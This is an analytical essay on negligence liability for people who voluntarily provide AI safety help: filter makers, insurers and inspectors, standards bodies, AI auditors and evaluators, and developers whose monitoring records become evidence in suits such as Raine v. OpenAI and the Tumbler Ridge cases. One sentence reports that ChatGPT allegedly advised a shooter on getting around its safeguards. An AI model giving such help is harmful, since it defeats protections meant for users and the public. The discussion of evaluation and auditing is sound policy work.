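A helper can displace other help even if nobody has decided to rely on the helper. In *Zelenko v. Gimbel Bros* (1935), a woman fell ill in a department store. The plaintiff alleged that the staff moved her to the store's infirmary and left her there for six hours without medical care. She died. The New York trial judge assumed that the store had owed her nothing and could have left her where she fell. But he reasoned that a bystander would then surely have called an ambulance, and the staff had put her where no bystander could see her. He refused to dismiss the case, ruling only on the plaintiff's allegations, which the store could still dispute.

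The Illinois Supreme Court decided a more extreme case in 2003, *Wakulich v. Mraz*. Two brothers put a pillow under the head of an unconscious 16-year-old at their home and checked on her from time to time, but stopped others from calling 911. She died the next day. The court allowed the claim that the brothers had assumed a duty to her, because they had taken complete charge of her care.

The best argument for the assumption-of-duty rule is that, without it, a careless helper could displace a careful one without being liable for the resulting harm. In *Defensive AI*, Gringras applies this argument to chatbots that answer medical questions. A worried person who gets a vague, soothing answer may be less likely to see a doctor than someone who gets no answer. The group's filter can similarly deter a user who was about to call a friend, which may explain some of the 5 new harms it causes.

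Free safety tools can also displace better ones. Suppose adopters would otherwise have bought a commercial filter that left only 20 serious harms a year. The free filter leaves 45, so displacing the commercial one leads to 25 more serious harms a year. If an adopter canceled a subscription to switch, that would be good evidence of reliance, but reliance would be harder to prove for an adopter that never looked for an alternative. The group would still be liable only if it had been careless, and offering a filter that is worse than someone else's is not careless in itself.

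The rule serves a good purpose when help replaces other protection, but its critics have a stronger case when the people being helped would otherwise have had none.

### Suits over the 40 harms that the filter misses

The 5 suits over harms that the filter causes cost a careful group an expected $1.5 million a year, or $300,000 each. If the 40 people whom the filter failed to protect can also sue, and do so on the same terms, there will be 45 suits:

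45 × $300,000 = $13.5 million a year

The group's expected cost would be nine times as high, and eight ninths of it would come from harms the group did not cause. A less effective helper would also have more potential plaintiffs than a more effective one. If the filter prevented 90 harms rather than 60, only 10 people could complain that it had failed to protect them.

Most of the 40 claims ought to fail, though. One ground for liability is increased risk, but under the *Restatement (Third)* the filter did not increase these people's risk, because they would have suffered the same harm without it. In the 1928 New York case *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.*, a water company was not liable to the owner of a building that burned down for lack of water. *Duty Under Negligent Breach of Contract Claims* explains the decision on the ground that the building would also have burned if the company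 had never existed.

The older text is less clear, because it refers only to a failure to use care that "increases the risk". A plaintiff could argue that the right comparison is with a careful filter. Almost any careless omission would then increase the risk, and the requirement would do very little to limit claims. A medical case gives this reading some support. According to Gringras, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's decision in *Hamil v. Bashline* (1978) lets a patient recover under section 323 by showing that negligent care raised the risk of harm, without proving that good care would have prevented it. Suppose the group carelessly skipped a test that would have caught 10 of the 40 missed cases. Each plaintiff would have only a 25% chance of being one of the 10, so all 40 would lose under the ordinary standard of proof but might get to a jury under the relaxed one. However, a hospital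 has a patient in its care, and few courts are likely to be as lenient toward people who sue developers of free software.

Most of the claims will also lack reliance. A user who doesn't know about the filter cannot have relied on it. The chatbot's operator might have relied on it, but only if it dropped or postponed some other precaution. In the Supreme Court of Mississippi's *Hartford Steam Boiler Insp. & Ins. v. Cooper* (1977), an injured worker lost a claim against an insurer that inspected machinery, partly because his employer had kept its own team of mechanics. An operator that keeps its human reviewers after installing the filter is in a similar position to that employer.

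The last possibility is that the group took over the adopter's own duty to its users. This is potentially the most dangerous for the group because it requires neither reliance nor increased risk. Courts disagree about how much of the duty a helper must take over. In *Peredia v. HR Mobile Services, Inc.* (California Court of Appeal, 2018), the parents of a young man killed by a tractor at a dairy sued the dairy's safety consultant. The consultant argued that it had only assisted the dairy and had never fully taken over its responsibility for safety. Some courts would accept this defense because they require the helper to replace the other party's efforts, not just add to them. The California court held that a paid, independent consultant could owe a duty after taking on only part of the employer's job.

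This argument is hard to apply to the volunteer group. A company that downloads a free file hasn't obviously delegated anything to the volunteers, who may never have heard of the company. The argument becomes more plausible if the group signs an agreement to handle self-harm safety for a particular chatbot, or tells adopters they can leave the problem to the filter.

The group will save much less from these defenses if it has to gather evidence before it can use them:

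| What happens to the 40 claims | Expected annual cost of all claims |
|---|---|
| Nobody brings them | $1.5 million |
| Judges dismiss all 40 early, at $20,000 each | $2.3 million |
| Judges dismiss 30 early, but 10 plausibly allege reliance and go ahead | $5.1 million |
| The group defeats all 40, after spending $100,000 on each | $5.5 million |
| All 40 go ahead on the same terms as the other 5 | $13.5 million |

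When nobody has relied on the filter, the result should normally be close to the second row. But whether an adopter relied on it and exactly what the group agreed to do are questions of fact, which judges often can't resolve from the complaint alone. In the dairy case, the consultant had a handshake agreement worth $24,000 a year, and the parties disagreed about what it covered. Nearly six years after the accident, the California Court of Appeal sent the case back for further proceedings. Under these assumptions, $13.5 million is therefore best read as an upper limit for a careful group, and a realistic figure is probably well below that but above $1.5 million.

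### Why it matters what the group says it will do

A helper's duty covers only what the helper undertook to do. In the Illinois case, two parents, the Hutsells, told their teenage son that they would not allow drinking at his party and would monitor it. According to the complaint, they saw guests under 21 drinking and did nothing. One of these guests, 18-year-old Daniel Bell, crashed his car into a tree afterwards and died. The Illinois Supreme Court dismissed his mother's claims. The Hutsells had taken no real step towards stopping the drinking, and they had told only their son about their plan, so no guest could have relied on it. The court also said that liability would discourage people from offering help and would punish them for "thinking out loud".

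It mattered that they had said nothing to the guests, because under the *Restatement (Third)*, a promise alone can create a duty if somebody relies on it. If the volunteer group announces that next month's version will recognize teenage slang, and an adopter puts off buying a tool that already does, the group may have taken on a duty before writing any code. The group would be safer announcing features once they work.

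The Third Circuit applied the same limit in July 2026. A manufacturer had installed paint pumps at an Army depot and spent between half an hour and two hours showing workers how to operate them. Two months later, static electricity ignited paint-thinner vapor, killing two workers. The survivors and the families argued that the manufacturer should have taught the workers to work safely, since it knew more about the hazards and had told users to read its safety manuals. The court held that the manufacturer had agreed to teach people how to use the pumps, and that neither its knowledge nor its warnings expanded that commitment. It compared the manufacturer to a landlord who provides one security guard and whose tenants therefore cannot expect the protection of two.

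The group can therefore publish a long list of known dangers without promising to deal with them. It can also define the filter narrowly. Suppose it states that the filter checks only English text, and 15 of the 40 missed harms arise in voice calls or other languages. Those 15 claims should fail early because the group never undertook to protect those users. If each then costs $20,000 instead of $300,000, the $13.5 million falls to $9.3 million.

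A narrow description has to match what the group does. If a page calls the filter "experimental" in small print but "complete protection" in its headline, the small print will not help the group much in court. Gringras scorns AI companies' disclaimers, comparing them to a sign denying responsibility for pedestrians next to a crossing guard in full uniform. The comparison seems right for a company that advertises its chatbot's medical knowledge, but too pessimistic about warnings in general.

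The lighthouse case is a useful counterexample because the Coast Guard eventually won it. After a trial, the Eastern District of Louisiana found in *Indian Towing Company v. United States* (1959) that the Coast Guard had inspected the light three weeks before the accident and could not have foreseen the failure of a very reliable switch. The official list of lights also marked this one with a "U" for unwatched, with an explanation that such lights may go out. The tug's master had no tide tables and a broken depth finder, relied completely on the light, and kept going when he no longer knew where he was. It's hard to say how much the warning contributed to the outcome, since the Coast Guard had also been careful. But the warning was specific and true, and sailors could tell from it that they needed another way to find their position. An equivalent for the filter might be a statement that it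 misses about 40% of serious cases, that nobody monitors its performance, and that adopters should keep human reviewers.

A warning or a narrow description gives the group less protection from liability for the 5 harms that the filter causes. Those plaintiffs can rely on the ordinary duty not to injure people carelessly, which doesn't depend on what the group promised.

### When the volunteers stop

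Volunteers may lose interest, change jobs or have children, and the rule does not force the group to maintain its filter forever. Under a comment to section 323, which the Illinois Supreme Court quotes, a person who helps for free may normally stop at any time, unless the help has left the other person worse off than before.

Whether the group can simply stop providing the filter therefore depends on what adopters have done since it was introduced. If they kept their other precautions, ending the filter returns harms to the original 100 a year, and the group should owe nothing for that. If they dismissed their reviewers, as in the example with 120 harms, the group has a problem similar to the railroad's. The Sixth Circuit would have held the railroad responsible for withdrawing its watchman without notice, even if it had then done everything else that safety reasonably required.

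Giving notice usually solves the problem and takes little effort. The New York Court of Appeals wrote that if the police had been short of staff, telling the school principal would have been enough to avoid liability. The group could put an end date on its download page, email the adopters it knows about, and have the filter display an error when it meets a version of the chatbot that it doesn't support. The error message is particularly valuable because a filter that fails silently, like an unlit lighthouse, doesn't warn the people relying on it. Adopters also need time to act on the notice. Rehiring reviewers might take two months, so an announcement that support ended yesterday would not be much better than none.

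Giving notice is harder with free software, because people copy it and the group may not know who is running it. Reasonable care doesn't require the group to find every copy. The Coast Guard could not telephone every ship either. The Eastern District of Louisiana found that it broadcast a warning as soon as it learned that the light was out, almost two days after the tug ran aground.

The rule gives groups a reason not to maintain the filters they publish. If a group maintains its filter well for five years, adopters have good reason to trust it and let their other precautions lapse, so the group risks more liability for a careless mistake or a sudden departure. A group that publishes the same filter once, labels it unmaintained and never touches it again has a much smaller duty, but its filter will become less useful with every new version of the chatbot.

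## The exposure of inspectors, auditors and standards bodies

Outside evaluators usually examine and report on systems that someone else built, so a person who sues them will generally complain about a danger they missed. Insurance companies have faced suits like this since at least 1890, because many of them inspect the factories and building sites they insure. Those suits are the closest precedent for the liability of people who evaluate AI.

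### The Jacksonville hoist

In March 1957, 19 workers leaving a courthouse construction site in Jacksonville, Florida, stepped onto a hoist at the fifth floor. The cable broke, the emergency brake did not hold, and the platform fell to the ground. Seven died and the others suffered severe injuries.

Florida's workers' compensation law protected the general contractor from suits by its employees. Eighteen plaintiffs instead sued the makers of the cable and the hoist. They also sued American Mutual, the contractor's insurer, whose engineer had been inspecting the site for free. The jury cleared both manufacturers and ordered American Mutual to pay $1,569,400. An intermediate court threw out the award, but the Supreme Court of Illinois restored it in *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope Corp* (1964).

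The judges relied heavily on how American Mutual had presented its inspections. It had advertised that its safety engineers worked closely with customers to prevent accidents, and its engineer, H.D. McClain, wrote to the contractor after his visits about making the site safe. He said he made seven visits, averaging about four hours each. The contractor had no safety engineer of its own and followed every recommendation he made.

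McClain missed a worn cable. The contractor had slowed the hoist by adding a used pulley wheel from its own yard. The wheel was just under 10 inches across at the bottom of its groove, while the manufacturer's wheels were 16 inches, and an expert testified that a 10-inch wheel would wear out the cable 2.5 to 5 times as fast. By the day of the accident, 21 feet of cable had practically disintegrated. A proper inspection meant wiping off the grease, running a hand along the cable and checking it with a magnifying glass, but McClain only looked at part of it. He explained that the hoist was not classified as an elevator, although two workers testified that they had seen him ride it.

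American Mutual argued that nobody had relied on McClain to inspect the hoist, that it had no control over the equipment, and that it had never fully taken over the contractor's duty to inspect. The Supreme Court of Illinois rejected all three defenses. It reasoned that reliance would matter if American Mutual had failed to inspect at all, but the insurer had inspected and done it badly. Its duty therefore covered anyone foreseeably in danger.

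This goes further than section 324A, which came out the following year and requires increased risk, reliance, or taking over another party's duty. American Mutual did not make the hoist more dangerous, but the plaintiffs might well have won under section 324A anyway, because the court saw merit in their argument that the contractor had relied on McClain.

### How insurers protected themselves

Insurers responded by rewriting their policies. The older standard clause permitted the company to inspect. *What Price Liability for Insurance Carriers Who Undertake Voluntary Safety Inspections* (Boynton and Evans, 1968) reports that the new clause added that the company had no obligation to inspect, and that neither an inspection nor a report was an undertaking to determine that the property was safe. An industry official acknowledged in 1965 that recent court decisions had prompted the change.

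An injured worker never signed the policy, so this clause cannot waive the worker's rights. It can help show what the insurer agreed to do, much as a narrow description of the self-harm filter limits what the volunteer group undertakes. Wickert notes in *Insurer's Liability for Negligent Inspections* that inspection reports usually include similar wording when the policy does not.

Iowa and Wisconsin passed statutes protecting insurers from liability for their safety inspections. In New Hampshire, the state supreme court let a worker sue the employer's insurer over careless monthly inspections of an air compressor that had exploded. The legislature then redefined "employer" to include the employer's insurer, which gave the insurer the same immunity from employees' suits. Boynton and Evans cite 13 other states whose workers' compensation laws did the same.

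These immunities are less harsh than they sound, because workers' compensation pays injured employees without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. A chatbot user who hurts herself after a bad evaluation of the chatbot's safety has no such scheme. An immunity copied from these statutes would therefore leave her worse off than an injured construction worker.

### Inspecting for one's own purposes

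Michigan's courts gave insurers a broader defense after two industrial accidents. In 1969, a feed mill exploded, killing three workers and injuring three more. The insurer's inspector had visited at least four times a year, and seven months before the explosion he had warned managers about the thick dust in the air. But he never warned them about a small loader whose red-hot muffler probably set fire to the corncob meal it was unloading. In 1971, a crane operator at a steel plant jumped from his cab to escape an electrical arc. Engineers working for the plant's fire insurer had inspected the plant twice a year, for about a week each time. Juries awarded $3.66 million to the mill workers and their families and $860,000 to the crane operator and his wife.

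In each case the trial judge overrode the jury and ruled for the insurer, although an appeals court reinstated the mill verdict. In *Smith v. Allendale Mutual Ins. Co.* (1981), the Supreme Court of Michigan sided with both trial judges. Section 324A applies only to someone who undertakes to provide services to another, and the court held that an insurer does not do this merely by inspecting, however often or thoroughly. The insurer may be inspecting to reduce its own claims or set a premium. Making recommendations to the customer doesn't change this, since they also reduce claims. An insurer would still owe a duty if it promised a complete inspection service, or if its advertising suggested that customers no longer needed to monitor their own premises.

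American Mutual could also have lost under this test because of its advertisements and McClain's letters. The Michigan rule matters most for an inspector who says little about the purpose of the inspections.

This rule favors self-interested inspectors over generous ones. An insurer that tests a companion chatbot to set the developer's premium could argue that it was protecting itself. Volunteers who run the same test for the developer could not, because their purpose is to protect the chatbot's users. The distinction makes some sense if people are more likely to rely on a test run for their benefit. But users who don't know about either test can't rely on it, and in that case the law would discourage the volunteers for little gain.

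### Whether insurers stopped inspecting

Several judges predicted that liability would end inspections. A dissenter in the hoist case wrote that no insurer would dare offer limited inspections again. In 1966 a federal judge in the District of Columbia warned that employees and the public would suffer if insurers withdrew. Boynton and Evans share this concern, but they give no figures for inspections before and after the decision.

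The limited evidence suggests that insurers changed their paperwork and kept inspecting. The feed mill's insurer inspected it at least four times a year from 1963 until the explosion in 1969, although a Michigan company may have taken little notice of an Illinois court applying Florida law. Decades later, Wickert still described such inspections as routine and successful suits over them as rare. We don't know whether inspectors became less thorough or gave their customers less advice.

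Inspections reduce the claims insurers pay, which gives insurers a reason to inspect that volunteers lack. Suppose an inspection costs $5,000, prevents $20,000 in claims on average and adds $4,000 in expected liability. The insurer still saves $11,000 by inspecting. A volunteer evaluator would bear the same $9,000 in costs and receive none of the $20,000, so the fact that insurers kept inspecting is weak evidence that volunteers would.

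### Paid safety consultants

A consultant hired to improve a business's safety can hardly claim to be inspecting for its own purposes. The consultant in the 2018 dairy case instead argued that it had, at worst, failed to prevent an accident, and that California law made an agent liable to outsiders only for active wrongdoing. The trial judge agreed and ruled for the consultant without a trial.

The California Court of Appeal disagreed, applying the elements of section 324A. The consultant had clearly undertaken to provide services, since it accepted payment from the dairy and inspected the site. It should also have recognized that these services were necessary to protect the dairy's workers, because that is the purpose of safety inspections and training. The court held that taking over part of the dairy's own duty was enough, drawing on an Arkansas decision that had found it irrelevant whether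 a consultant has the power to make its client fix anything.

The parents still had to prove that the consultant was careless and that its carelessness caused their son's death. Less than four weeks before the accident, the consultant had run a training session on tractors and front-end loaders, which the driver attended. That session is evidence that the consultant took care, but also that it had taken on the job of training drivers. To show carelessness, the parents relied partly on a written safety plan that the consultant had obtained from a vendor and, they alleged, never checked against the safety rules. An AI evaluator could face a similar accusation if it ran a standard set of test questions on a chatbot without checking whether the questions suited the chatbot's users.

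### Bodies that write standards

Standards bodies are further from the injury, since they may never see the product that hurts someone. Courts disagree about whether standards bodies owe a duty to the product's users, even in cases about the same organization.

The National Spa and Pool Institute was a nonprofit trade association whose volunteer members wrote suggested minimum standards for swimming pools. It did not check whether builders followed them. In *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987), a New Jersey court held that the institute owed no duty to an injured swimmer. The Alabama Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *King v. National Spa & Pool Institute* (1990). In 2000, a Washington appeals court upheld an $11 million verdict for a man who had hit the bottom of a pool after using a diving board. The institute's share was $6.6 million, or 60%.

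Heidt (2010), in *Damned for Their Judgment*, argues that these verdicts ask juries to second-guess unavoidable trade-offs. According to expert testimony in the Washington case, a pool of this type would need to be more than 22 feet deep to remove the risk of a diver hitting the bottom. Such a pool would cost more, and more people would drown in it. A jury that sees only the injured diver may find the standard too shallow, while another jury could find it too deep in a drowning case.

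Anyone who wrote a standard for self-harm filters would have the same problem. In the earlier example, the sensitive setting prevents 60 harms and causes 5, and the moderate setting prevents 58 and causes 2. A standards body may face suits from the 3 extra people injured if it recommends the sensitive setting, or from the 2 extra people left unprotected if it recommends the moderate one. The federal government is generally immune from suits over this kind of judgment by its agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can therefore publish AI guidance with much less legal risk than a private body publishing the same text.

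The blood-bank case *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* shows that influence over an industry can increase the risk of liability. A patient contracted HIV from a transfusion in 1984, before there was a direct test for the virus. The association had not recommended an indirect test that might have screened out some infected donors. A jury held it 30% responsible, and the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1996. The association inspected and accredited blood banks, which had strong reasons to follow its standards, whereas the pool institute only made suggestions. Heidt argues nearly the opposite, that the more a private body acts like a government regulator, the stronger its claim to some of the government's immunity.

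The pool institute went bankrupt, and by the fall of 2002 it faced more than $50 million in tort damages. Heidt notes that the usual liability policies for associations exclude bodily injury, the harm that safety standards are supposed to prevent. The institute emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 under a new name and set up a separate foundation to develop standards. The pool industry kept writing standards after liability ruined the group that had been writing them, but a small AI standards group with no industry behind it might not recover from a similar bankruptcy.

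### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI evaluators now see much more of what they evaluate than McClain saw of the cable. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. According to *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

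METR is a private nonprofit, so it lacks the protection that government bank examiners share in against suits over their judgments. An evaluator that has agreed to assess a developer's systems looks more like the dairy's consultant, because it provides one party with a safety service meant to protect others. Working for free would not change this. Researchers who test a public chatbot on their own initiative are in a better position, since they can argue that they provided no service to the developer.

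An evaluator can limit its exposure by being precise about what it examined. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers only one section of an Anthropic risk report, on whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. A person harmed by a chatbot's advice on self-harm could not plausibly claim that METR had undertaken to check for that in this review. The review also lists the unpublished material that METR considered, including five passages missing from the public report and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four developers, states that redactions removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted.

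Reliance is harder to limit, because people commission audits in order to rely on them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to publish conclusions that users, investors and insurers can trust without seeing a developer's secrets. Telling readers not to rely on the report would reduce an auditor's legal risk, but it would make the audit nearly worthless.

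Reliance on a favorable report is most dangerous when it leads a developer to drop its own checks, much as a chatbot company might let its human reviewers go after installing the filter. Before issuing a favorable report, an evaluator could therefore ask the developer to commit to continuing its internal testing.

An auditor could also put an expiry condition on its report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse when an important assumption stops being true, for instance because the developer has changed the model. They propose this to keep audits accurate, but an expiry condition would also make it harder for a plaintiff to argue that the auditor had vouched for a version it never saw.

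A plaintiff must also show that a careful evaluation would have prevented her injury, which depends on what the developer would have done with the results. This was easier to show in the hoist case, where the contractor did everything McClain suggested, than in the feed mill case, where managers had largely ignored their inspector's warning about dust. An evaluator whose advice developers usually follow does more good, but it also has a weaker defense when it misses something.

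Besides access and publication, the term that would matter most to an evaluator is an indemnity, a promise by the developer to pay the evaluator's legal costs and any judgment against it. An indemnity would not change an injured person's rights. But an evaluator that relies on a developer to protect it from ruin may be less willing to criticize that developer. An indemnity that covered gross negligence would also remove much of the evaluator's financial reason to be careful.

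### Whether careless auditors should pay

The usual argument for holding auditors liable is that developers choose and pay them, so a developer who dislikes a critical report can hire someone else next time. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, discuss an audit of HireVue, which sells AI hiring software. The auditor found that HireVue met a legal standard for nondiscrimination, but the audit did not cover the models more likely to be biased or the data behind their recommendations. A nondisclosure agreement then prevented the auditor from answering critics who called the narrow audit misleading.

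Reputation may not solve this problem. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, points out that an established accounting firm has a reputation to protect, while a new AI auditor may grow fastest by pleasing clients. Established firms have a different conflict of interest if they also sell consulting to the companies they audit.

European courts have disagreed about whether a certifier was liable for failing to detect a fraud. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and TÜV Rheinland, the German body that had certified the company's compliance, missed it. A plaintiff argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to inspect business records or make unannounced visits, and left liability to national law. French courts then found TÜV Rheinland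 liable to thousands of victims, while Germany's top civil court cleared it. Langenbucher expects similar uncertainty for bodies that certify AI systems under the EU's AI Act. The Act requires them to carry liability insurance, but it doesn't make clear whether this must cover claims by injured people. The EU's new product liability rules do not cover certifiers, because they are not manufacturers.

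The main argument for limiting auditors' liability is that their fees are tiny compared with the harm a widely used AI system can do. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may rationally refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where an independent check is most valuable. They also worry that a developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its share price.

For example, a hypothetical auditor charges $300,000 for work that costs it $250,000, leaving a margin of $50,000. For a low-risk system, it faces a 0.1% chance of a $10 million judgment, an expected cost of $10,000, so it takes the job. For a high-risk system, it faces a 1% chance of a $100 million judgment, an expected cost of $1 million, so it would have to charge $1.25 million to break even.

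However, an auditor can't pay more in damages than it has. An auditor with $3 million in assets would expect to lose only $30,000 on the high-risk job and might accept it at the original price, while one with $20 million would expect to lose $200,000 and would refuse. Liability could therefore drive away the auditors with the most to lose and leave the riskiest systems to firms that have little financial reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

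Liability also does little to prevent narrow audits like HireVue's. Since an auditor's duty depends on what it undertook to do, it can most easily reduce its liability risk by examining less. Even a careful auditor may struggle to predict what a court will expect. Langenbucher observes that experts still dispute the meaning of basic terms such as "fairness", and that cautious auditors might respond by demanding precautions that aren't worth their cost.

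Brundage and colleagues offer no evidence that auditors have turned down work, and several of the paper's contributors belong to groups that would benefit from protection, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The paper's prediction resembles those judges made about insurers in the 1960s, but it is more plausible for auditors, who earn only a fee and do not share in the savings when a system becomes safer.

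*AI Auditing* and *Frontier AI Auditing* also propose disciplining AI auditors through a supervisory body, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the firms that audit American public companies. The body could repeat an audit to check the result, publish its criticisms and withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation. Such supervision might catch bad audits before anyone got hurt, whereas people can sue only after an injury. But it would not compensate the people whom a bad audit failed to protect.

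For that reason, Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and want to avoid a gap in which neither the auditor nor the developer is liable. A legislature could easily create such a gap by accident if it protected careful auditors and also adopted Farley and Lansang's suggestion to suspend claims against a developer while it fixes the problems an audit has found. A person injured during the repairs might then have nobody to sue.

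## When a company's own monitoring and testing is used against it

A company that checks its own product for dangers creates records of what it finds, and an injured person's lawyer can demand those records once a lawsuit begins. To win a negligence case, the plaintiff has to show that the harm was foreseeable, most easily with a document showing that the company foresaw it. The law may therefore discourage companies from checking, since a company that never checked has no such document.

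Unlike outside helpers, developers owe care to the people their products endanger whether or not they monitor anything. But the suits against them are the first real test of how courts treat voluntary safety work on chatbots, and outsiders' findings end up in the same files as the developers' own. If a red-teamer emails a developer a list of prompts that produce self-harm advice, the developer can no longer say it didn't know about the problem.

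### How safety records become evidence

The best-known example involves the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 13-year-old boy suffered severe burns in such a collision, and his lawyers used Ford's own crash tests to show that it had known of the weakness. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so the punitive award would have been much harder to win without the tests.

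Ford could have avoided this by fixing the tank. A company that finds a flaw and promptly fixes it creates records that help its defense. The knowledge problem is worse when a search turns up more dangers than anyone can fix, or dangers that nobody knows how to fix, as often happens with AI models.

The volunteer group has a similar problem. Statistics alone put the chance that its filter injured any particular plaintiff at one in nine, so a plaintiff needs something like a chat log to win. If the filter sent the group a copy of every conversation it interrupts, these logs might show why it wrongly reassures people and help the group cut the new harms from 5 to 2. They would also give injured people the proof they lack. If the group keeps no logs and judges dismiss all 5 suits early, it pays about $0.1 million a year. If it keeps logs and uses them to improve the filter, it faces 2 suits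 at an expected $300,000 each, or $0.6 million. Keeping logs and using them to reduce injuries therefore costs the group an extra $0.5 million a year, not counting the cost of testing.

The difference will be smaller if the chatbot's operators keep their own logs, since plaintiffs could get those instead. The group also can't wait until it expects a lawsuit and then delete its files, because courts can punish a party for destroying evidence at that point.

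### The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that its moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations or sent them to a human reviewer, and that it uses similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

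If the allegations are true, the flags help the parents because they suggest that the danger was foreseeable and that the missing precaution would have taken little extra work. OpenAI had already built the detector and only had to act on it. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its formal answer that November, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

It is less clear whether a company "knows" what its software has recorded if no employee has read it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. No company could have trained people read all of those conversations the same day. A jury could still find that OpenAI should have known about a user whom its system had flagged hundreds of times. Software can also end a conversation without a person reading it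 first.

Other complaints use OpenAI's safety work against it. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit over the death of a user named Shamblin, in which the plaintiffs list OpenAI's detailed data on his suicidal thoughts as part of its failure to take care. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a complaint alleging that ChatGPT's drug advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics", an allegation that depends on OpenAI having written such metrics.

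A warning from an outsider can also be used against a company. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman who says she reported a user to OpenAI. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. A professional evaluator's report would probably be stronger evidence. A plaintiff can often use such a report to show that the developer was warned, even if hearsay rules prevent her from using it to prove that the warning was correct.

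### The Tumbler Ridge suits

In June 2025, OpenAI flagged and banned the account of a user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Employees debated whether to alert the police, and the company decided against it. The user opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, the user, then 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not told the police about the banned account.

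Victims and their families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. Thirty new plaintiffs in September brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's government also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. That allegation could be particularly damaging because, if true, employees recognized the danger and proposed a precaution that would have taken very little effort.

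OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). By November it was also arguing that conversations with AI should receive the same First Amendment protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). In an argument that became public on December 7, OpenAI denies having the same duty to warn as a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

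OpenAI's records also help its defense. Bot Mutiny reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests over 1,800 times and urged her to get professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also says that she complained about the newer, more cautious version and that her use then fell by more than 90%. A company that kept no records could not make these points. But a plaintiff could ask why OpenAI kept serving someone whose requests it had refused so often.

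The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has not yet ruled on the duty argument, but on December 3 she rejected OpenAI's request to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, British Columbia privacy law and an American statute on electronic communications. Corley found none of these sufficient and allowed only narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Developers therefore can't count on courts to keep such records private, even if they win the case.

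### Whether knowing about a danger creates a duty to warn

Plaintiffs can establish a duty more easily when they claim that the chatbot itself made things worse. The Raines, for example, plead strict product liability and negligence, neither of which depends on a duty to rescue anyone. If ChatGPT's answers contributed to Adam's death, the case is about causing harm, and the flags help show that OpenAI was careless. Some of the Tumbler Ridge accusations are similar. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter, and Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its safeguards.

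The complaint that OpenAI failed to call the police is different because it concerns harm the company did not prevent. Knowing about a danger does not normally create a duty to act on its own, so the victims need an exception. The most obvious one is a special relationship between OpenAI and the shooter.

California's leading case on this exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and he later killed her without anyone having warned her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect that person. The state legislature later limited this duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

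OpenAI has good reasons to resist the comparison with a therapist. A therapist has professional training and a limited number of patients, while ChatGPT's users are mostly strangers to the company, and many of them write fiction about violence. Even a therapist might have no duty to warn if a patient described a shooting without naming a target. But some users do confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist. OpenAI could also read every word, and its staff thought the conversations serious enough to discuss calling the police, so it is hard for OpenAI to say that the danger never occurred to anyone. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, by contrast, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

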